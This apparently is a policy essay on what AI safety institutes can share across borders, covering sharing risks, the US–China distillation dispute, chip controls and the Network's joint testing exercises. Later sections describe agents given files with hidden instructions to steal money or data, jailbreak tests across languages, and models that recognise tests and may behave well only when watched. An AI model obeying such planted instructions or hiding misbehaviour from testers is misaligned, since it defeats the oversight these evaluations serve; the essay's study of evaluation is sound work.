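Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm claims, such as that a training run used no more than a stated amount of computing power. Confirming a claim does not make the model better, and the parties can decide beforehand which facts to check, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed on the resolution of the cameras. The remaining risks come from the equipment. Engineers who design a checking device for a chip may need to know the chip in detail, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its owner guards it. A partner could also build a flaw into the equipment and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

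Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers discovered some years ago that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. The instruction was useful for testing, and some developers have since built it into their models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress toward it. Tests for biological, nuclear and cyber threats draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard, unlike tests for false or biased answers.

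Infrastructure covers software for running tests and shared computers for experiments. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing high-level testing software such as Britain's Inspect. A shared computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to develop a harmful system, although the other partners would have some chance of noticing.

Simple safety measures are also easier to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is one of several works to draw on Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety assistance. It argues that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. Early nuclear locks were simple enough to share, and a definition of what counts as an incident is simpler still.

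### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are expert judgments that Bucknall and colleagues based on game theory, published work and their contact with other specialists. They did not count leaks from past projects or estimate how many months a rival had gained from a leak. A rating of "moderate" therefore doesn't correspond to a measured quantity, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a given project deserves it.

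None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings probably match the US and British governments' worries better than the Chinese government's. A Chinese official might consider devices that report on computer use much more dangerous than a joint test of chatbots, especially if Americans had designed the chips.

The comparison is also slightly uneven. Protocols get a low risk rating partly because negotiators can avoid sensitive subjects, whereas the rating for evaluations includes tests for biological and cyber threats. Evaluations would look considerably safer without those tests, and protocols would look worse if they covered security secrets.

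Bucknall and colleagues chose not to examine what cooperation in each area would achieve, which is their largest omission. A ranking by risk alone favours work that changes little. A shared glossary is very safe, but a joint method for stopping agents from escaping their test environments might prevent far more harm, even if it gave a rival something useful.

A country can benefit from helping a rival with safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system. The same holds for today's AI agents. If an American containment method stops a Chinese agent from breaking into an American hospital, the United States gains from having shared the method.

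*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". It cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea that such research is often an area of mutual interest, but makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. This claim is more optimistic than the ratings, which reach moderate for two of the four areas.

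Still, the document is evidence that researchers from rival countries can work together. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as China's Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab. But they produced a list of research priorities, which carries little risk, so the document is weaker evidence that they could exchange results.

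### Safety research that makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that also makes a model more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This reduces harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for.

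Governments could limit sharing to safety research that has a low measured correlation with general capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes such a limit for a fund that would pay for safety research. It accepts that nobody can separate safety from capability cleanly. Roughly, if the most capable models also tend to score best on a safety measure, improving that score may be much the same as making the model more capable. But a correlation among existing models does not show whether a rival's engineers will later find a new use for a method.

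Some safety methods could help a rival without making its models smarter. A technique that makes a model obey its owner more precisely reduces the risk that the model escapes control, but also helps an owner who wants to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason. It proposes more research on preventing an AI takeover without giving anyone such precise control over a model. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives a related warning about censorship but opposes stopping alignment research because badly aligned models already hurt people.

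A government that shares alignment methods with a rival has to consider who will give orders to the aligned AI. This concern hardly arises with tools that keep an agent inside its test environment, so containment tools are probably easier to start with than methods for making AI obedient.

### What the British and American institutes could share

Most safety institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes from 2024 until late 2025. China is not a member. Britain and the United States know more than most members because frontier companies operate in both countries and give the two governments' institutes access to models.

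Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes rules for what these two institutes should share with the other members of the Network. Thurnherr also worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two proposals are not fully independent. Before sharing useful information, officials would check whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak could advance capability research or threaten national security. They would share information that raises none of these concerns with every member by default and decide unclear cases individually. They would not share clearly sensitive information with the Network, but might still share it privately with trusted allies.

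| Tier | Information | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; research agendas; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; incident definitions | Low |
| Decide case by case | Early research results | May include capability research |
| Decide case by case | Risk estimates and forecasts | May show attackers which models are worth stealing |
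| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods | Could help people draw out dangerous abilities |
| Decide case by case | Test results, once the model is public | Could damage relations with the developer |
| Withhold from the Network | Reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies | Reveal weaknesses that thieves could use |
| Withhold from the Network | Test results before release; access to unreleased models | Could reach competitors or rival states |
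| Withhold from the Network | Model weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets | Could let rivals catch up or criminals misuse the model |

Thurnherr puts testing software in the safest tier, although infrastructure came last in the earlier ratings. The two judgments are compatible because Thurnherr's category covers programs like Inspect and excludes shared computers.

The most restricted tier includes some of the information other governments would most want. A report of a break-in at a frontier company could warn them of a stolen model, and a bad test result is most useful before release, when the developer can still act on it. Thurnherr allows for less detailed incident reports, which would be enough for many warnings. In June 2026, for example, Australia needed to know that an agent had entered its Medicare statistics service and how it got in, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

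Sharing has smaller drawbacks too. Staff spend time preparing material, and an institute may find it harder to abandon a research plan once others have adopted it. If every institute uses the same test, they may all miss the same danger. Thurnherr also expects the tiers to need frequent revision, and wants narrower categories because results can be much more sensitive on one subject than on another.

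### A biological-weapons test, part by part

Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased American model to find out whether it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The institute then has a method, a set of questions, a score and advice about mitigation. These carry quite different risks, but officials who treat them as a single secret will share none of them.

The British can safely tell other institutes how many questions they asked, who graded the answers and how many attempts the model had. Other institutes need these details to interpret the results. For example, a model with a 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt will score about 30 percent if it gets one attempt per question, but about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if the testers count the best of ten independent attempts. The prompts and tools that drew out the model's best answers are sensitive,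 because a criminal could use them on a similar model.

Leaking the test questions would do more harm. A good set shows which steps in making the virus are hard and what a correct solution looks like. It also becomes less useful as a test if a developer trains a model on it, even by accident. Institutes can sometimes avoid sending the questions. Early trials suggest that secure computing environments can run a test while keeping its contents private, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

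Full transcripts of the test have the same problem, because they contain the model's answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests removing sensitive passages that readers do not need and restricting who sees the riskiest reports.

Thieves can use a model's test score to judge whether the model is worth stealing, and a competing state can learn from it that a line of research works, even though the score does not explain how to build the model. The score belongs in Thurnherr's most restricted tier until the model is released, after which officials would decide case by case whether to share it. They could reduce the risk by reporting only whether the model passed an agreed threshold, although other institutes would then have to trust the British grading.

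Neither framework properly covers mitigation, which may be the most valuable kind of safety knowledge to share. One possible safeguard is a filter that removes weapons-related material from a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues list shared filters among the research priorities for biological security. They also warn that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and that users can bypass the safeguards on dangerous biological and chemical abilities. If a Chinese developer used a British filter on the training data for its next open-weight model, people everywhere would be a little safer. A rival would learn little from the filter's general design, but an attacker could use a list of the material it missed to work out where to look.

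| Part of the test | Bucknall and colleagues' risks | Thurnherr's tier | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Minimal, as a protocol | Share by default | Publish |
| Prompts and tools | Could improve a rival's models | Case by case | Trusted institutes only |
| Questions | Expose sensitive knowledge | Case by case, as part of detailed methods | Keep at home, or run in a secure environment |
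| Score | No separate rating | Withhold before release, then case by case | Report a threshold result early, the figure later |
| Mitigation | No separate rating | Depends on whether it contains company secrets | Publish the design, withhold known gaps |

The limits in the last column are stricter than Thurnherr's on questions. Other people can improve a prompt after it leaks, but nobody can make a leaked recipe secret again. The safest package for a Chinese institute, which is outside the Network, would be the general method and the filter design, the two parts that would also help it most in making Chinese models safer.

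### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, has made even a harmless exchange harder to defend in Washington. On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models, often through resellers that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

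Some of the dates in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after DeepSeek had published the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, and the error would not refute the wider accusation.

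Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day, calling on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", crediting China's progress to self-reliance and asking for more cooperation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had been less categorical in private at a July meeting in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries this Reuters account, which relied on people familiar with the talks.

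Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They published the work openly and warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original research.

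Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us". If he is right, distillation is more likely to shrink the American lead than to end it.

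The dispute makes sharing safety knowledge politically harder, but it does little to increase the technical help a rival would get. Chinese developers who can already collect a released model's answers in bulk gain almost nothing more from an incident definition or a testing standard. Methods that testers have used on unreleased models could help them more, because they cannot collect those models' answers.

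Measures against distillation could also interfere with safety testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts with very heavy use and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An institute in Seoul or Nairobi that put thousands of automated questions to a public model might be mistaken for a distiller. It would then be testing altered answers without knowing it, unless the company had registered the institute's account beforehand.

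### Chip controls

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The rule mainly addresses Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips by the rule's performance measure.

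China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

The rule does not forbid sharing a safety standard or sending an alert. It would complicate a joint computing cluster if Chinese companies used enough of it, and Bucknall and colleagues had already rated such a cluster among the riskier ideas. Chip controls also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to distil. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly, which matters most to a company short of computing power. Each government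 can therefore cite the other's behaviour to justify its own.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. This could help, since its officials know which exchanges the controls still allow. But Chinese negotiators must discuss safety with a department that helped write the restrictions. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC after the summit that competition would not affect the understanding on human control of military AI, according to AsiaOne. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

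### Secrets among allies

The chip rule also affects friendly countries. Singapore hosted the meeting that led to the 2026 consensus on research priorities, and the State Department lists it among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November. A day later the United States announced that most exports of advanced chips to Singapore would need a licence, because someone might divert them to China. The same rule abolished an export-control category for model weights, which the Trump administration had already decided not to enforce. This removes one possible obstacle for American companies that want to let the British institute examine their weights.

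Companies are often the larger obstacle. Unless the law requires them to cooperate, they can cut off an institute's access if its reports reach a competitor. Thurnherr therefore expects institutes that share carelessly to end up with less information to share. The problem would shrink if governments could demand the information, but companies would still have secrets worth protecting.

Competitors can sometimes cooperate without sharing their secrets. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models in 2025. Neither had to give the other its tests or an unreleased model. Institutes could copy this arrangement, although it does not work for models that are still secret.

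Officials also face legal limits. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's confidential information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Nuclear weapons information is even harder to share, because American law treats weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone works them out. A question used to test an AI model, or the model's correct answer, could therefore be secret before an official has read it. Biology has no equivalent rule, which leaves more to officials' judgment.

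Such laws have limited cooperation between close allies before. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed an act that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. The United States and Britain now routinely exchange intelligence with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The Network also includes countries outside that group, such as Japan, Kenya and Singapore, so the British institute may be allowed to share a secret with Australia but not with Kenya.

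*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint public-private project. China would probably remain outside the project but could exchange information with it, as parties to arms control agreements do. A joint project would replace many separate negotiations over secrets with one, but it would also put the most valuable secrets in one place, where a single spy could do more damage.

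A more modest remedy is for a company and an institute to agree, before testing begins, on what the institute may share. Their contract could let the institute tell named partners whether a model passed a threshold, and warn any government at once about a danger to that government's systems. Officials would then not need permission from the company's lawyers during an emergency.

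## Whether joint evaluations produce results governments can use

Permission to share a test result helps only if the government that receives it can interpret it. Two institutes can ask the same model the same questions and report different scores, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese. The best evidence on how serious these problems are comes from three joint tests of AI models that members of the Network of safety institutes have published since 2024.

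### The Network

Ten members founded the Network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became coordinator there, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now describe their purpose as the science of measurement, which they link to public trust in AI and its adoption.

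Dropping "safety" from the Network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its parent agency, the US standards body NIST, later announced the members' points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The United States has thus remained in the Network while rejecting global governance of AI elsewhere.

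In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed those points in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state what a test is for, make their methods repeatable, report their uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not settled what information to share, or how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and filters around the model.

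Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that software marks, often using another AI model as the grader. It recommends that evaluators compare the automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample and always mark different models' answers in the same way. Evaluators may prompt models differently when measuring the most each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

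The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, or the interpretation of results. A government worried about catastrophic risk needs most of these. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members started with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first, and plan to give agents particular attention next.

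### Three exercises

The joint exercises became more ambitious over eight months, moving from school arithmetic to agents that handle bank details. Two of the exercises had a separate strand on cyber attacks.

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Size | How often human and AI graders disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public tests, one of them in 14 languages | Not measured |
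| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 translated prompts, ten languages | More than 5% in six languages; 18.9% in Japanese |
| Languages, cyber strand | Britain | Mistral Large | 800 and 130,000 attempts on two tests | None reported |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks per model in each of nine languages | 15–36% for one AI grader, 23–41% for the other |
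| Agents, cyber strand | Britain | Two other unnamed models | 119 tasks, usually ten attempts each | None reported |

### The pilot

American, British and Singaporean testers chose easy public tests for the pilot because they wanted to study the testing process. One was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren on which leading models already scored near the maximum. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States used the same examples. The model still scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8 percent in Britain's and 96.4 percent in the American one, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

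To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and had set different limits on how much it could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 and its error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so about three-fifths of the mistakes it first recorded came from the test set-up.

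The institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American institute gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7 on a measure that combines precision with completeness. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore, where testers showed it four examples, and 73.3 in Britain, where they showed it none. Although nobody made a mistake, if a government had set a threshold of 80, the model would have reached it only in the American test.

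The institutes were measuring slightly different things. The American score is a better estimate of what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is closer to what it does with little help. When an ability is dangerous, governments should usually care more about the higher score, since a determined attacker will also work on the prompts.

The Americans also tested the model on general knowledge in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. However, they had supplied the worked reasoning in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers.

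### Ten languages

The next exercise used native speakers from nine institutes. Singapore gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes then checked them. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. The paper does not reveal which model was which, so a government could not have used the comparison to choose between them.

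Safeguards in other languages performed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The main weakness was jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

The AI grader's most common mistake was to rate an answer as safe because it included a disclaimer. When someone asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair, the model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The AI grader rated this answer as factual and cautious, while the human grader thought it helped the user invade the man's privacy. The two graders disagreed in this way on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, more than the 11-point gap between the two models' average scores. A government that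 relied on the AI grader alone could not be confident about which model was safer in Japanese.

Some disagreements arose because national laws differ. One prompt tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian testers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Countries differ less about nerve gas than about copyright, but they also differ about privacy and financial crime.

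The institutes also gave Mistral Large two sets of cyber tasks. Having learned from the pilot, they agreed on prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British testing software, so they did not have to reconcile results afterwards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating any of the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

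### Agents

In July 2025 the institutes tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. A third group was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of prepared messages when one contained a password.

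In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the larger model behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 percent. These rates are far below those for conversation in the earlier exercise, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks had changed.

The pass rates also count technical failures and unsafe behavior together. An agent failed an innocent task if it could not work the email program or if it emailed a password to a stranger. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of innocent tasks. A more capable successor might make fewer technical errors and still leak passwords, or it might complete frauds that the tested model bungled. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the frequent technical failures made it hard to judge how safe agents would be as they improved.

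The sample of 156 tasks is also small, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, not counting any mistakes in translation or marking. The institutes ran the main test once for each model and language, and put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

AI graders did worse on agent tasks than on conversations, and they were usually more lenient than people. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for what it had already done, but an AI grader sometimes passed it because it had not finished. If an AI grader disagreed with people on 16 percent of tasks, always by passing what they had failed, the larger model's average pass rate would appear to be 62 percent instead of the 46 percent found by human graders. But people also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal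 data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber strand on two open models, labelled E and F. They used two tests, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking exercises, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of test mattered most. Model F solved more than half of the Intercode tasks using 125,000 tokens, but barely 5 percent of the Cybench tasks with slightly more tokens. A government would therefore learn little about a model's hacking ability from a pass rate without knowing which test was used.

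Most other settings had little effect. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Making the model's choices more random reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. Doubling the token limit hardly helped Model E, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts. In the pilot, however, results had differed by up to 9 points between prompts. Testers therefore cannot use a standard adjustment to correct for a different set-up, and may have to run the test again.

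Repeating the tasks also mattered. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49 percent of the Intercode tasks, and Model F did so in 57 percent. An attacker may need only one success, so a single attempt per task can make a model look safer than it is. Five attempts gave nearly as reliable an average as ten, which is useful for institutes with little money.

### What has followed

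The whole Network appears not to have run a fourth exercise as of early December 2026. The nearest successor is a test by Singapore and South Korea, which Singapore AISI summarised in January 2026 in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The two institutes investigated a problem from the July 2025 exercise, that agents often mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, according to the full report by Singapore AISI (2026).

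The institutes used the same scenarios but separate testing systems, so each could see whether the same failures appeared in the other's results. They also made the simulated data more realistic, because agents had reacted to obviously artificial settings. In South Korea's runs of two scenarios, agents completed 81.4 to 100 percent of the work correctly but scored 60.8 to 88.9 percent for safety, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). In one of Singapore's scenarios, two models completed the whole task correctly in every run but never in a fully safe way.

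The two institutes scored success and safety separately, which avoided the main weakness of the earlier pass rates. The result shows that even an agent that does its job well may need someone to check what it sends out, and an employer or a ministry could use that finding directly. However, it concerns ordinary office work, and only two of the Network's ten members took part.

### Who ran the tests

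A joint test can give every member the same report even if some members could not repeat the test themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recording what each institute did in each of the three exercises. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the exercise on agents.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
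|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya went from marking and analysing Kiswahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, with its own scoring rules. The AI graders then disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's experts were well placed to notice such errors but had little control over the grading. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the errors.

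National wealth is only part of the explanation, since Canada has no recorded runs either. Canada and Kenya may have preferred to specialise in languages and analysis. Adan and colleagues relied on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. These reports also do not always agree. For example, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a leader of the exercise on agents, whereas the institutes' own report credits Singapore and Britain with leading the exercise's two strands.

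The American absence also had less practical effect than it might seem, because testers in the cyber strand used a version of Cybench that America's CAISI had written.

Unequal capacity matters most when a new model appears. Kenya has a permanent institute with a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own for testing. If a developer releases a model with better Kiswahili, Kenyan officials may have to wait for Singapore to test it. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and keep the right to reuse the tools.

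Some of this would be cheap. The testing software is free, and Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation in the same study, used only about 20 hours on high-end processors for its own speech-recognition research. Testing a frontier agent costs much more, but an institute that could run even small tests could check part of a larger partner's results.

### From better methods to decisions about release

The exercises did improve testing. After the pilot, institutes agreed on their set-up in advance. After the language exercise, they added a second AI grader and hid the AI grades from human markers, who might otherwise have copied them. The gains are modest, but a government that skipped these steps could easily mistake a software fault for evidence that a model is dangerous or safe.

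However, the institutes did not design the exercises to decide whether a model is safe to release. The models they named were already public, and most of the questions concerned ordinary crime, privacy and office work. Only the cyber strands came close to catastrophic risk. The institutes also set no score in advance that would count as too dangerous. After the Seoul meeting, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first who will use a result and what result would change their decision. For example, a developer might delay a model's release if it completes a certain kind of attack in more than one of ten attempts.

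Outside the Network, Britain and the United States have come closer to producing results governments can use. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The results could help the developers fix problems beforehand, but the institutes published them only after each model was released, so other governments learned of them too late to object.

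### Access depends on the developer

Testing before release usually requires the developer's consent, because only the developer has the model. The White House kept such tests voluntary when it completed its framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Singapore has relied on agreements with individual companies. It signed one with Microsoft in June to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October Anthropic promised Singapore technical exchanges on evaluating its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

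Companies are more willing to explain how a model works and help testers get the most out of it when access is voluntary than when it is compelled. But under a voluntary arrangement, a company can choose which institute sees the model, for how long and with which safeguards switched on. It has the strongest reason to refuse access when it expects a bad result or when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

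The EU's AI Act is a partial alternative because it allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. This power mainly covers models already on the European market. It would probably not cover a model used only inside a company, like the agent in the Medicare breach.

More access would not solve everything. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) asked how outside evaluators' access to AI companies could produce useful results. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but that the science is still immature and people question the evaluators' independence. The joint exercises support the concern about the science, since the institutes got the arithmetic scores wrong at first despite having complete access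 to Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights are public.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead when a model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In the exercise on agents, testers asked an agent to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. It complied, but described the task as a simulation and warned the user to act responsibly in simulations. Testers counted at least seven such cases in English, two with the larger model and five with the smaller. Clumsy simulated tools caused many of them, but in some the agent seemed to recognise the simulation without such clues.

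In that case, the agent may have looked more dangerous than it was, because it recognised the test and might have refused a real request. It is worse for a government if a test makes a model look safer than it is. This could happen if the model behaves well only when it notices a test, or hides an ability that would lead its developer to withhold it from release.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let m be the share of real tasks in which a model misbehaves, and r the share of test tasks that it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise acts as it would in real use, testers will observe misbehaviour in

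m × (1 − r)

of tasks. Suppose they run 156 tasks and see no misbehaviour at all. Ordinary statistics would let them say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1.9 percent. But if the model recognised 90 percent of the tests, the true rate could be ten times higher, or about 19 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the first figure without showing how large r is.

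Testers can reduce r by making tests more realistic, as Singapore and South Korea tried to do. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, although it may do so without writing that down. A third method is to remove clues that the model is being tested and check whether its behaviour changes. International work helps somewhat, because separate teams are likely to leave different clues. It helps much less if every institute uses the same public test, which developers may have included in their training data.

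### Accepting another country's result

If governments could rely on each other's tests, a developer would not have to repeat them in every country, and smaller institutes could concentrate on local problems. When the American company Scale AI partnered with the US institute, it offered a version of this in which developers could test a model once and choose to share the results with institutes in other countries. The collection of test results that the Paris signatories promised could serve the same purpose. But no member of the Network appears to have publicly promised to accept another's result in place of its own.

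Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have accepted each other's laboratory data on chemicals when the laboratory followed agreed methods and standards, but each member still decides for itself whether to ban a chemical. This arrangement would also suit AI, because Japan could accept a British measurement of a model's hacking ability without accepting British views about how much risk is tolerable.

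Governments would need to know exactly what the institute had tested. The pilot's organisers found that results can depend on the model's version and numerical precision, the prompts, the length limit and the marking. Developers also update their models often, so a result from March may not apply in June. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and other governments could use this as a minimum standard.

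Governments can reuse results about a model's abilities more easily than results about its safeguards. If a model can write working attack software for a British tester, it can do so for someone in Nairobi. But the joint exercises showed that refusals vary with language, so Kenya cannot rely on an English test of a model's safeguards to establish that the model is safe in Kiswahili. Kenya could accept the British results on hacking and run its own safeguard tests in Kiswahili.

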